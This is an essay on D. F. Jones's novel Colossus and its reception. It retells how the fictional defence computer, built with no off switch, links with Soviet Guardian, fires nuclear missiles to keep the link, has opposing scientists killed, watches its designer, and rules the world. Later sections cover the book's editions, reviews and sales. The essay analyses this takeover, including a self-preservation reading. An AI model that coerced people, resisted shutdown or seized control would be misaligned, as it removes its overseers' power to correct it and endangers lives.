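# D. F. Jones's novel Colossus (1966)

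## Who wrote Colossus, and what machine does it imagine?

*Colossus* is a science fiction novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, published in 1966. In it, the President of an enlarged American state gives a defence computer, also named Colossus, sole and irrevocable command of the country's nuclear weapons. The computer soon discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian. The two machines link directly and use both arsenals to take over the government of the world. Most of the book follows the scientist who designed Colossus, Charles Forbin, who has to act as its spokesman while he looks for a way to stop it.

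Dennis Feltham Jones was a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War and lived in Cornwall. Hachette Australia's page for *Colossus* gives his dates as 1917 to 1981, while other accounts put his birth in July 1918. He held the VRD, a decoration for officers of the Royal Naval Volunteer Reserve, which suggests he was a reservist, not a career sailor. *Colossus*, his first novel, appeared when he was in his late forties. He later wrote two sequels, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), and five other novels.

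The title raises the question of what Jones did in the war, because Britain then had a real computer called Colossus. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office Research Station, had built the first one by late 1943, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park had ten by the end of the war. The computer scientist Brian Randell, writing in Times Higher Education, explains that they used the machines against teleprinter messages between Hitler's high command and his army commanders. All of this was still secret in 1966. Randell (2012), in *A Turing Enigma*, recalls that he learned the machines' name only in the early 1970s, from Donald Michie, who had worked with them. In January 1972 the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, turned down Randell's request to declassify the work, and the government finally issued some photographs and a one-page description in 1975. Jones could have heard the name through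 his own service or from an indiscreet colleague, but there is no known evidence that he did. Since "colossus" is an ordinary English word for anything gigantic, coincidence seems the simplest explanation. The two machines also have little in common. The wartime Colossus did hardly any arithmetic beyond counting, and Michie told Randell that, once started, it ran by itself until somebody stopped it by hand, which nobody can do to Jones's Colossus.

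### The world of the novel

In the novel, the United States of North America (USNA) and the Soviet Union are still in a Cold War much like that of the 1960s. In his 2015 SFFWorld review, *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, Mark Yon notes how little China, Japan, India and Europe figure in the story and thinks the narrow focus keeps it tight. The focus also makes the plot possible, because anyone who commands the only two arsenals that matter has no rival left.

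The everyday technology in Jones's future is modest. Yon points to the remotely operated garage doors at the President's compound, which Jones describes as a novelty. The scientists exchange messages with the most powerful computer on earth by teletype, a kind of electric typewriter that sends text over a wire and prints the replies.

Accounts of the book disagree by more than 150 years on when it is set. A remark in chapter 17 implies that the Tunguska explosion, which flattened a Siberian forest in 1908, happened about ninety years ago, so the story would take place in the 1990s. Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, gives the second half of the twenty-second century. The two dates cannot both be right for a single continuous story, since Dellinger places the second novel only five years after the first. But his date is for the trilogy as a whole, and the sequels were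 published eight and eleven years after the original. Perhaps Jones moved the story forward when he returned to it, and Dellinger took his date from one of the later books. The 1990s is the better reading for the 1966 novel, though it rests on one remark.

Professor Charles Forbin, the central character, is a tall man in his early fifties and an internationally respected cyberneticist, an expert in how machines and living things regulate themselves. He has spent ten years working on Colossus, giving up love affairs and most other company for it. The President, whom Jones never names, is a short, overweight man of about fifty who is eager to have the machine running.

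The Colossus Programming Office (CPO), which works under Forbin, communicates with the computer. Cleo Markham, a thirty-five-year-old cyberneticist who is in love with Forbin, is one of its duty chiefs. Jack Fisher, another duty chief, is one of the country's leading mathematicians and a Soviet spy. Blake, a fat mathematician who chews cigars, later leads the CPO's efforts against the machine. Forbin's Soviet counterpart is Academician Kupri, the chief scientist of Guardian, who comes to share his fears.

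### How Colossus works

Colossus decides whether the country is under nuclear attack and responds if it is, a job that would otherwise fall to the President and the generals. It takes in far more data than a human staff could, and faster, so it can judge the country's position from moment to moment. If it finds a threat, it uses the missiles under its control. Dellinger describes a computer built to react automatically to nuclear aggression; no officer or politician has to confirm the order.

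Colossus is supposed to be safe because it "cannot act at all as long as there is no threat", according to a passage from the novel that SFFWorld quotes. This restriction depends on what counts as a threat, which Colossus itself decides. Its builders have in mind a Soviet attack, but the rule doesn't prevent the machine from treating something else as a danger to its mission, such as an order from its own government.

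The computer sits inside the Rocky Mountains, where its designers have sealed it off for military reasons. Kirkus Reviews quotes the novel's phrase "no human being can touch Colossus" and adds that nobody can turn it off either. The builders left out a door because a saboteur could use it as easily as a repairman, and an off switch because someone could capture it or frighten the President into using it.

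The CPO can still exchange messages with Colossus by teletype, but the staff cannot overrule the machine, and it can refuse their requests. The missiles stand in silos outside the mountain and crews still have to service them, so people have physical access to the weapons but not to the computer. Forbin and Kupri later try to use this access.

Forbin expected a very fast machine that would do what it was designed to do. Once activated, Colossus processes data more than a hundred times faster than his team had calculated and begins to think independently of the CPO. It then asks to communicate with Guardian. The request alarms Forbin before he has considered where it might lead, because the computer he built to watch and respond "shouldn't be able to ask at all", as Hachette Australia puts it. The request means that Colossus has formed a purpose of its own, and the President has already given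 it control of the weapons.

### The case for the handover

The President announces to the world that, as of eight o'clock that morning, Eastern Standard Time, the defence of the nation and of "the free world" has become "the responsibility of a machine". The publicity is part of the plan, since the machine can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it.

His first argument is that a machine has no temper, so it cannot start a war in a sudden rage. Another line from the passage in SFFWorld reads, "It shows no fear, no hate, no envy." A human leader might fire because he is frightened, or misjudge a crisis because he hates the other side. This is the most attractive part of the case, and it is correct about the machine. But fear and affection also hold people back. A president might hesitate to destroy a city because he can picture the people in it, and a machine without emotions would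 not.

The second argument is speed. Missiles leave very little time for a decision, and a computer that follows events as they happen can decide within that time, with better information than any cabinet would have. But nobody else can check the decision before it takes effect, so if Colossus is wrong, the President, having stood aside, learns of the mistake only when the missiles are already in the air.

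The third argument, deterrence, explains why the handover has to be irrevocable. An enemy may hope that a human president will lose his nerve, or die in the first strike before he can give an order, but Colossus will answer an attack whatever happens in Washington. Nobody can be bullied into calling it off, because nobody has the power to. If the President could take back command, the Soviet Union could pressure him to do so, and retaliation would again be uncertain. The deterrent therefore depends on the same irrevocability that later traps everyone in the novel. However, the argument assumes that the only danger comes from outside, so it leaves out the possibility of a dispute between the USNA and its own computer.

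Finally, Colossus would let the USNA keep a smaller army and spend the savings on welfare and progress. This is a real benefit if the machine works, but it also makes the decision harder to undo, because with a smaller army the country depends even more on Colossus. The President also has a personal motive, since he is eager to be rid of the burden of commanding the nuclear arsenal.

Forbin doubts that anyone should give absolute military power to a machine. He tells the President, who brushes the warning aside. At this stage Forbin fears side effects he cannot name, so his case is weak against a finished project whose benefits have been set out in full. It is also hard for him to object because he spent ten years building the machine.

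A colleague with similar worries suggests that scientists should be banned from reading *Frankenstein*, Mary Shelley's 1818 novel about a scientist who loses control of the living creature he makes. Forbin answers, in Dellinger's paraphrase, that it should be required reading for nonscientists. His point seems to be that the people who commission such machines need the warning at least as much as the people who make them. The reply could be read as shifting the blame, since Forbin built Colossus and the President only switched it on, but it also fits the story, in which Forbin has foreseen some of the danger and the President, who makes the decision, has not.

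### Would anyone build it without a safeguard?

Yon finds the creation of Colossus plausible but the characters too trusting. He thinks builders in a more cynical age would insist on years of testing and numerous safeguards. He notes Jones's answer, that safeguards would make Colossus vulnerable, and calls the reasons "plausible, but not great". That is about right, although the answer deals with safeguards better than with testing.

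The USNA's fear of infiltration is a fairly good argument against an off switch, because a safeguard in human hands is only as reliable as the people who hold it. Jones's best evidence that the fear is justified is Fisher, a duty chief in the CPO who is a Soviet agent. If the CPO had an off switch, he would be among the people closest to it. Keeping the switch secret would not help, because Fisher could report it to Moscow, and the deterrent would suffer as soon as the Soviet government knew that the Americans could call it off.

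Even so, the answer covers only one of two risks. An enemy might misuse a switch, and the machine might do something terrible that only a switch could stop. To leave the switch out, the builders must believe that the first risk is greater, and they have little basis for comparing the two before Colossus has run. They could also have compromised. A switch that needed several people in different places to agree would have been much harder for one spy to exploit, or the President could have handed over command for a year at a time. Each would have weakened the deterrent a little, and the designers might reasonably have rejected both, but the claim that any access is a weakness does not settle how much weakness is worth accepting.

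Jones's answer hardly works as an argument against testing. The builders could have run Colossus for a year on real information with the missiles disconnected, while the President and the generals kept command. This would have given an enemy no advantage, because the country would have been no worse defended than before. The Americans also were not racing a known Soviet rival, since Guardian comes as a surprise to them. A trial would probably have revealed Colossus's unexpected speed, its independent thinking and its request to talk to Guardian, because all three appear soon after it starts and none requires control of the missiles.

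It is less certain that the builders would have drawn the right conclusion from a trial. When Colossus asks for the link, Forbin is surprised, but he decides that the request fits its mission of defending the USNA and agrees. The team explained away this first warning even with the missiles connected, so they might well have done the same in a trial.

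## How does Colossus take command, and why do the attempts to stop it fail?

Colossus gains control of the missiles at the handover, but it still depends on people for almost everything else. It cannot lay a cable or service a warhead, and it learns about the world from data that others supply. Guardian becomes its ally, with the same strengths and weaknesses.

Summaries of the novel disagree about who first reveals Guardian. In Hachette Australia's summary, the USSR announces it. In Dellinger's, the Soviets announce plans for a computer and switch it on later. In SFFWorld's, Colossus finds the other machine and tells its astonished staff. Christopher Willard (2020) agrees with SFFWorld in *This Singularity Needs a Time-Out*, a Goodreads review. He quotes a line in which the furious President means to make the CIA "snap a good many more pencils" before he has finished with them. But a Soviet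 announcement would have embarrassed the CIA just as badly, so the line doesn't settle who revealed Guardian first. Most likely, Colossus reports Guardian to the CPO and the Soviet government then admits that it exists. If so, Colossus has almost immediately found something that American intelligence had missed, as its builders hoped it would.

Colossus's next request, for a direct line to Guardian, is harder to explain. Guardian asks its own makers for the same thing. In a conversation that James Steele (2022) quotes in his Goodreads review, Cleo Markham thinks Colossus could just possibly be "seeking intelligence", but says it would then have "a most tortuous mind". Forbin prefers "complex, possibly devious". Spying on an enemy computer would be part of a defence computer's job, and Forbin has already decided that the request fits Colossus's mission. Both governments approve, and the scientists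 switch on a transmitter. They could have refused, because neither computer has threatened anyone yet.

The two machines begin with mathematics as a common language, then move on to scientific theories that no human has thought of. Willard mentions new ideas about gravity and reports that Colossus compares all earlier human progress to a baby's crawling. The machines work too fast for either country's scientists to follow, so nobody can tell whether a given message contains physics or the position of a submarine.

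That uncertainty alarms the President and the Chairman of the Soviet Communist Party. They also worry that the machines have become more capable than their makers expected, but they agree to cut the link mainly because each fears the other government might learn his country's military secrets, even though the two computers now have more in common with each other than with the people who built them.

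### The missile ultimatum

Cutting the link ends contact between the machines, and both immediately demand the link back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. The computers could shoot both missiles down, but they refuse until the link is working again.

The leaders have very little to bargain with. They cannot recall or intercept the missiles, because they have given those powers away, and they cannot empty the target areas in the half hour or so an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. They can only restore the link, which they can do immediately and without any visible harm.

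The threat is hard to resist because the missiles are already in the air. If Colossus had only promised to fire, the leaders could have hoped that it was bluffing, but now people will die unless they act. They also cannot expect Colossus to lose its nerve, since the President has just assured the world, including Moscow, that it has no fear.

They give in, and the computers destroy the missiles. The explosions still kill thousands of people. Prytzkammer, the President's principal private aide, dies of fright during the crisis.

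People open the link between the computers willingly, and the computers use force only to restore it after people cut it. From then on, people can't control the computers by switching off the transmitter, because they can expect more missiles if they do. Dellinger merges the two stages by writing that the computers link themselves despite the efforts of Forbin's team.

The episode also shows how far Colossus has moved from its original task. It exists to defend the USNA, yet it lets a missile fly towards Texas to get its way in a dispute over a communication line. Perhaps it has calculated that the link will protect more Americans in the long run, but its makers can no longer use its original task to predict what it will do next.

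### From one demand to world government

Colossus and Guardian now take away the two governments' means of organising against them. They tap the hotline between Moscow and Washington, so the leaders can no longer confer in private. They also aim both arsenals at the rest of the world, so every country is under threat. According to Steele, some weapons are left over once each missile has its own target, and Colossus lets people dismantle this surplus.

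Colossus then announces that it controls the world. In the novel, it writes the statement and has the heads of state deliver it, according to another Goodreads review, by Chris Welbon (2012). Each population therefore hears its own government surrender. The statement opens "I am the voice of world control" and offers a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied death".

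The world powers in the novel obey because Colossus and Guardian can destroy their cities and have already fired on both superpowers. Mark Yon, reviewing the novel for SFFWorld, doubts that the powers would accept rule by a machine for the greater good. He is probably right, but in the novel they are not persuaded that it is.

Coercion explains the first surrender better than it explains Colossus's continuing rule. Two frightened leaders with half an hour to decide might well restore a link. But running the world takes the cooperation of millions of people for years, including the crews who maintain the missiles, and some of them might refuse even if the consequences were terrible. The missiles also don't explain why the people who do obey are so calm about it. Alexander Peterhans (2022), also on Goodreads, accepts that the characters have little choice but thinks they give in to Colossus's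 demands too quickly. He expected more argument, and at least some anger at Forbin and his team.

### The plan to disarm the warheads

Forbin and Kupri, Guardian's chief scientist, hope to disarm the computers through the missile maintenance crews. If crews in both countries secretly disable a few warheads at each routine visit, the computers will eventually be threatening the world with weapons that don't work, and nobody will have to break into the mountain or out-argue Colossus.

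The plan gives almost no protection until it is nearly complete, because Colossus could still destroy many cities with half its warheads. The conspirators therefore have to keep the work secret until it is finished, and a single discovery by Colossus would defeat them.

Secrecy is difficult because Colossus has chosen Forbin as its spokesman and wants to know everything he does. It keeps him under what Dellinger calls virtual house arrest, with cameras and microphones in his office, his house and, according to Willard, the yard. Colossus hears every instruction he gives his staff.

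He gets round this by telling Colossus that humans need sex regularly. Colossus does not understand the need, but it allows him private visits from Cleo, who pretends to be his mistress. They whisper in the bedroom at night, and she carries messages between him and the colleagues Blake is organising against the machine. Pam Baddeley (2021), another Goodreads reviewer, adds that Cleo accepts a demotion so that Colossus will not know she is a leading scientist. The romance soon becomes real, since she already loved him.

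This is the only time the humans clearly outwit Colossus. It can check claims about missiles or mathematics itself, but it has to take Forbin's word about human desire. The trick gets the conspirators a private room and a messenger, but it cannot hide what the maintenance crews are doing in the silos.

The resistance also loses Jack Fisher, the duty chief who has been spying for the Soviet Union, when he breaks down under the strain of dealing with Colossus. His spying can hardly matter by then, because the two governments are on the same side, but the CPO has lost one of its best mathematicians.

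The Soviet scientists fare much worse. Soviet agents behead Kupri on Guardian's orders for "anti-machine activities", and the computers then have other members of his team killed as redundant. Willard suggests that Colossus wants to leave Forbin as the only scientist who knows how it works. That seems likely, because the linked machines need only one human expert, and a second group would be another source of trouble. The killings leave the plan without its Soviet leader and the people who understood Guardian best.

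Colossus, a computer under a mountain, can punish one particular person by ordering people to do it. Presumably they obey because they fear a missile strike on their country if they refuse. If so, Colossus can use its missiles to enforce much smaller commands than the surrender of a government.

The sabotage in the USNA continues after Kupri's death, until Colossus detects the tampering and detonates a nuclear warhead in an American silo. The crew had evidently not made the warhead safe, either because they were still working on it or because they had disabled less than they thought. The conspirators had counted on their access to the warheads, but Colossus still had the power to set them off.

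Colossus then punishes the USNA by firing a Soviet missile that destroys Los Angeles, a city of about two and a half million people when Jones was writing. Almost none of the victims can have known about the sabotage, and the explosion in the silo had already exposed it, so the attack can only be meant to deter another attempt. The policy of certain retaliation was supposed to deter the Soviet Union, and Colossus now applies it to the USNA.

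### The case Colossus makes

Forbin is arguing with Colossus about its plans for humanity when he learns of the silo explosion. They can now speak aloud because Colossus has had the scientists build it a voice to its own design. Steele complains, fairly, that until then the characters talk endlessly to one another about what the machine wants and never ask it. Asking might not have changed Colossus's mind, but the leaders might have learned how much the link mattered to it before they cut the line.

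Colossus offers an end to war, material plenty and rapid progress in knowledge, and demands obedience in return. Welbon quotes its terms: "We can coexist, but only on my terms." When Forbin points out that it is late in the day, Colossus replies that "man can work in shifts". It has also ordered him to build a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight, off the south coast of England, and to evict the people who live there. According to Willard, Colossus will go on protecting humanity while the new machine pursues knowledge and truth.

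Colossus defends the killing by arguing that it may be right to kill millions of people now if that prevents tens of millions of deaths later. Willard connects this with negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and raises the usual objection that painlessly killing everyone would end all suffering. But Colossus wants fewer deaths, so the objection does not apply to its argument. Many people who reject negative utilitarianism would still accept that fewer deaths are better than more.

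Colossus misapplies the sum because the deaths in Los Angeles are certain, while the tens of millions would die only in a war that might never happen. To justify the attack, Colossus would have to show that war was likely and that no milder punishment would have stopped the sabotage. It would also have to explain why it needed to rule, since once the two computers had agreed not to fight each other, they could have prevented a nuclear war between the superpowers by refusing to launch.

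The novel's central argument is that Colossus's takeover can follow from its task of protecting the USNA from attack. As long as governments command weapons, one of them may start a war through anger, fear or error, which is the President's reason for the handover. This applies to the USNA's own government too, so a machine that takes the task seriously, and has the means, could conclude that it should control every government. It would not have to hate anyone or disobey its instructions. Welbon reads the book this way, and describes Forbin slowly realising that Colossus's aims follow from his own team's programming.

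Steele thinks instead that Colossus takes over to protect its own existence. The two readings are compatible, because Colossus cannot protect anybody if it is shut down, but neither explains everything it does. Colossus first kills over the loss of the link, which doesn't threaten its existence. Preventing war also doesn't require a machine for knowledge and truth. Colossus appears to have become curious as well as protective, and its curiosity is harder to trace to anything its builders asked for.

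The plot shows convincingly that a computer that commands the weapons and can't be switched off can turn a small demand into a large one, and that resistance needing months of secrecy is likely to fail against it. But Jones has to assume that the computer would want to do this and that Guardian would agree. Enemies built the two machines for opposite purposes, so one might expect them to remain rivals, each trying to learn the other's secrets. In that case the ultimatum would have failed, because Colossus would have shot down the missile heading for Texas. Jones could reply that cooperation serves both missions, since neither country can be attacked if the two computers rule together. But the machines reach their understanding too quickly for any human character to follow, and the reader has to take it on trust.

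### "Never"

After the destruction of Los Angeles, Forbin asks Colossus to kill him. Colossus replies that in time Forbin will come "to respect and love me" (quoted in Dellinger), and that other people will too.

Willard finds it odd that a machine without emotions should predict love. At a press demonstration early in the novel, Colossus answers a question about love only by printing "LOVE IS AN EMOTION", and Forbin tells the reporters that a computer can neither feel an emotion nor evaluate one. By the end, Colossus says that it has every attribute of the human mind except emotion, which it regards as something to study. It could predict love without feeling it, much as a doctor can predict pain. The prediction is not absurd, since people have often grown attached to rulers who kept them safe and fed. But Forbin and Cleo have been exploiting Colossus's ignorance of the subject, which is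 a reason to doubt its prediction.

Forbin answers "Never!", and the novel ends with the same word as a question, "Never?" Willard takes the question as Colossus's reply, which would make it a confident taunt. Neil (2018), another Goodreads reviewer, reproduces the ending with quotation marks around only the first "Never". If his punctuation follows the book, nobody speaks the second one, so it would belong to the narrator or to the thoughts of Forbin, who may already be less sure than he sounds.

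## How was the novel published, reviewed and sold?

The London publisher Rupert Hart-Davis brought out *Colossus* in 1966 as a 246-page hardback. G. P. Putnam's Sons published the New York hardback on 12 January 1967 (Kirkus Reviews, 1967), priced at $4.95. Berkley Medallion followed with a 60-cent American paperback that October. Pan published the first British paperback in 1968 for five shillings.

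Most of the prices below come from Author Wars, a website that collects details of science fiction editions. 45worlds, a site for collectors, gives the same price for the Pan paperback.

| Date | Publisher | Edition | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Hart-Davis, London | Hardback | – |
| January 1967 | Putnam, New York | Hardback | $4.95 |
| Probably 1967 | Putnam, New York | Book club hardback | – |
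| October 1967 | Berkley Medallion | Paperback | 60 cents |
| 1968 | Pan, London | Paperback | 5 shillings |
| 1968 | Goldmann | German paperback | DM 2.80 |
| 1970 | Berkley Medallion | Film tie-in paperback | 75 cents |
| September 1976 | Berkley Medallion | Paperback | $1.25 |
| 1984 | Mondadori | Italian paperback | 3,500 lire |
| 2015 | Venture Press | E-book | – |
| 2017 | Tantor | Audiobook | $22.95 |
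| Probably 2020 | Gateway | Paperback | – |

For the American book club edition, 1967 is a better guess than the 1966 given in library catalogues. A 1966 date would put it ahead of Putnam's own edition, and book clubs normally reprint what a trade publisher is already selling or is about to sell. Texas A&M University's library catalogue gives the year in square brackets, which usually means that the cataloguer supplied it instead of copying it from the title page. It probably came from the copyright notice, which would give 1966 because the novel came out in Britain that year.

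Berkley's numbering of its own printings is unreliable. It labelled both the 1970 film edition and the 1976 edition the second printing, though Author Wars points out that the 1976 one must be at least the third. Open Library, an online catalogue, dates the 1976 reprint to August, but the date printed in the book is September. Open Library also lists later Berkley editions from 1977, 1978, 1980 and 1985. If each of these was a real printing, Berkley printed the novel seven times in eighteen years.

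James Bridges wrote the script for Universal's film of the novel, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry, *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, dates the film to 1969, perhaps the year of production. It competed for a Hugo Award in 1971, and the Hugos honour work from the year before, so it was released in 1970. Berkley's tie-in edition, with the actors Eric Braeden and Susan Clark on the cover, also came out in 1970.

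Tony Westermayr translated the novel into German for Goldmann, which published it in a science fiction series that added one title a month. The translation is 170 pages long, compared with 221 for the Pan edition. German usually takes up more room than English, so Goldmann either used small type or cut the text.

By 2013 the novel was out of print in the United States, and the novelist William Hertling (2013) found only a few used copies on Amazon. In 2015 Mark Yon wrote for SFFWorld that the trilogy had long been out of print in Britain too, and that second-hand copies were not cheap. Venture Press, a digital science fiction imprint, had just issued the books for the Kindle, and Yon bought all three for a few pounds. According to Author Wars, Gateway, an imprint of the British publisher Orion, was selling the first sequel as an e-book by 2019. Gateway seems to have added a paperback of *Colossus*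 in 2020.

### The first reviews

Kirkus reviews books ahead of publication, mainly for librarians and booksellers. In the issue of 1 January 1967, its reviewer warned readers to "watch out for this giant" and called the novel's impact stunning. The reviewer mostly retells the plot, finds no fault with the book, and comments on Jones's writing only to say that he handles his material with "precision and assurance". Kirkus has also posted a second version of the review, under the same date, that omits the warning and the remark about the novel's impact. An editor may have removed or added this praise, but both versions include the comment on Jones's writing.

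Alastair Bevan reviewed the novel in February 1967 for *SF Impulse*, a British science fiction magazine. He thought the theme familiar but found Jones's handling of it compulsively readable. Science fiction readers had certainly met the idea before, for example in Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), in which engineers join all the computers in the universe into one, which announces that it is God and kills the man who tries to switch it off. The Kirkus reviewer, writing for a general audience, by contrast presented the machines' capacity for free thought as a shock.

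The newspaper reviews survive mainly as lines that publishers have picked out for advertising. Lume Books' page for the Venture Press edition quotes four:

- The *Sunday Citizen* gave "full marks for this technological horror story" and called it "real SF".
- The *Chicago Tribune* called it "a whip-cracker".
- The *Yorkshire Post*'s reviewer wrote, "It chilled my blood".
- *The New York Times* called it a "horrifying instalment of the man vs. machine competition".

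The quoted reviewers praised the novel for being exciting and frightening, and none of the four quotations mentions the characters. A publisher leaves out whatever a reviewer disliked, so the quotations don't show the reviewers' overall opinions. The *Times* line is also less flattering than it looks, because "instalment" implies one more episode of something the reader already knows, which was Bevan's view too.

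Judith Merril, one of the most influential science fiction critics, reviewed *Colossus* in the December 1967 issue of *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, according to Author Wars. Her review must have been short. According to SF Magazines, a blog that covers old issues story by story, most of her column was about *Dangerous Visions*, Harlan Ellison's anthology of deliberately shocking stories, and it ended with short reviews of a few other books. The blog does not report her opinion of *Colossus*.

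### Later readers

Hertling, who also writes novels about artificial intelligence, thinks the technology in *Colossus* is unrealistic for any period, including the 1960s. He concedes that novelists today can much more easily make such a machine believable. The book still frightened him, because Colossus is cleverer than its opponents, watches everything they do and does not care whether people live.

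Yon was also more impressed than he had expected. He praises the "cracking pace" and rising tension, and compares the book with John Wyndham's disaster novels and Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain*. He is less happy with the passages that interrupt the story to explain gadgets, and finds the characters rather crude, with a lot of manly drinking and pipe smoking. He admits to enjoying the novel more than he thinks he should have. When he posted the same review on The StoryGraph, a website where readers rate books, he gave the novel three stars out of five.

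Speculiction's blog post *Review of Colossus by D.F. Jones* (March 2026) makes much the same complaint about the characters. Forbin and the others seem more like types than human beings, and the reviewer read on through some scenes only to learn what would happen next. The ending at first seemed forced, abrupt and perhaps not an ending at all. On reflection, the reviewer decided that Jones had followed his idea to its logical conclusion, and considered this the most interesting thing in a largely derivative novel.

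That second thought seems right. A conventional thriller would have let the sabotage work, or at least left Forbin with another plan. Jones lets Colossus win, and readers hoping for a rescue had no sequel to turn to for eight years.

The Speculiction reviewer also compares Colossus with the AI of 2026 and thinks Jones came surprisingly close. Jones saw that such a machine would need large amounts of information to learn from and would be able to interpret sounds and images. The reviewer also credits him with the insight that an AI can only connect things people already know. This is less convincing, because Colossus and Guardian exchange new theories in the novel, and the claim is also out of date for real AI.

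The romance has aged worst. Yon was surprised by how openly Jones writes about sex, and found what it reveals of Forbin endearing and "wincingly embarrassing". Speculiction calls the treatment almost juvenile. Hertling asks whether demoting a female scientist to be Forbin's assistant and having her sleep with him was really the only way to get messages to him in secret.

The most detailed case against the book comes from dee9401, a StoryGraph reader who enjoyed the trilogy in the 1980s but gave the first volume one star after rereading it years later. One objection concerns an early press conference with five reporters. Jones presents the English, French, Russian and American reporters as the best in their profession. The fifth, M'taka, represents "Pan Afric" and is "a good, solid reporter, but outclassed by the rest". He asks no questions and wishes he had studied science. Jones made the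 only African the weakest of the group, and he also treats Africa as if it were a single country.

There are other objections to how the novel treats women. The narrator calls men by their surnames and women by their first names, so Professor Forbin is "Forbin" but Dr Markham is "Cleo". Forbin's secretary, Angela, has no surname. Cleo thinks about her looks more often than her work, and becomes catty towards Angela once she has Forbin to herself. Forbin calls the mind of Colossus "complex, possibly devious", and immediately adds "almost feminine".

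Readers often excuse an old book's treatment of women because of its date, and dee9401 considers that excuse for Colossus. It is weak here because Jones had thought about the subject. He says outright that the women of his future have thrown off their old roles and become men's equals, but his own scenes contradict this by having them fetch the coffee. He therefore can't be excused as simply carrying the manners of 1966 into the future out of habit. Cleo's demotion is easier to defend than the rest because her disguise depends on it.

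Another reader, Thomcat, wrote on Worlds Without End in 2023 that sexism and racism are built into the story, and wanted a modern version without them, involving the United States and China. Others mind less, including a five-star reviewer on The StoryGraph who calls the book "pleasantly dated". Ratings of the book there range from one star to five.

### How many copies did it sell?

None of the publishers, catalogues or reviewers mentioned here gives a sales figure. NetGalley's *Colossus The Boxset*, a listing for the 2016 e-book of all three novels, calls the trilogy "bestselling" but cites no figure or bestseller list. Publishers use that word freely. The printed editions are better evidence of sales, though they mostly show what publishers expected to sell.

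The quick American paperback is weak evidence that anyone outside Putnam believed in the book. Putnam had owned the paperback's publisher, Berkley, since 1965, so it didn't have to persuade another company to bid for the rights. Pan's edition is slightly stronger evidence, because Pan was a separate company from Hart-Davis. Pan also set prices for Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and Canada, so it hoped to sell the book well beyond Britain.

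The book club edition shows that the club expected its members to want the novel, but it may have added many copies to Putnam's total or only a few. In VJ Books' *Why can't I find a first edition of D.F. Jones' Colossus?*, a collector in Texas who owns the club editions of *Colossus* and its first sequel describes giving up on finding first editions after several years. The American bookseller replies that the British firsts are "quite scarce". Hart-Davis probably printed few copies, as publishers tend to do with a first novel. Scarcity does not mean that the book was unpopular, because public libraries bought many hardbacks of this kind and wore them out.

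Berkley printed more copies in 1970 to tie in with the film, but they may not have sold quickly. Author Wars records that some copies have a publisher's sticker on the cover raising the price from 75 to 80 cents, so Berkley evidently still had unsold copies when it raised its prices. Its next known printing came six years later. Either the tie-in printing was large or demand after the film was modest, but the dates alone don't show which.

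The reprints that began in 1976 are the best sign of lasting demand, because publishers do not usually reprint a book when they have many unsold copies. If Open Library's dates are right, four of them appeared between 1976 and 1980. The last sequel came out in 1977. A new book in a series attracts readers who want to start with the first, so the sequels may have helped sell *Colossus* as much as it helped sell them.

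The novel seems to have sold steadily in paperback for almost two decades without being a great bestseller. It was then out of print for most of the next thirty years, which probably wouldn't have happened if it had sold in very large numbers, although a dispute over rights could also explain the gap. Its return in 2015 is weak evidence of demand, since a publisher can keep an e-book on sale at almost no cost.
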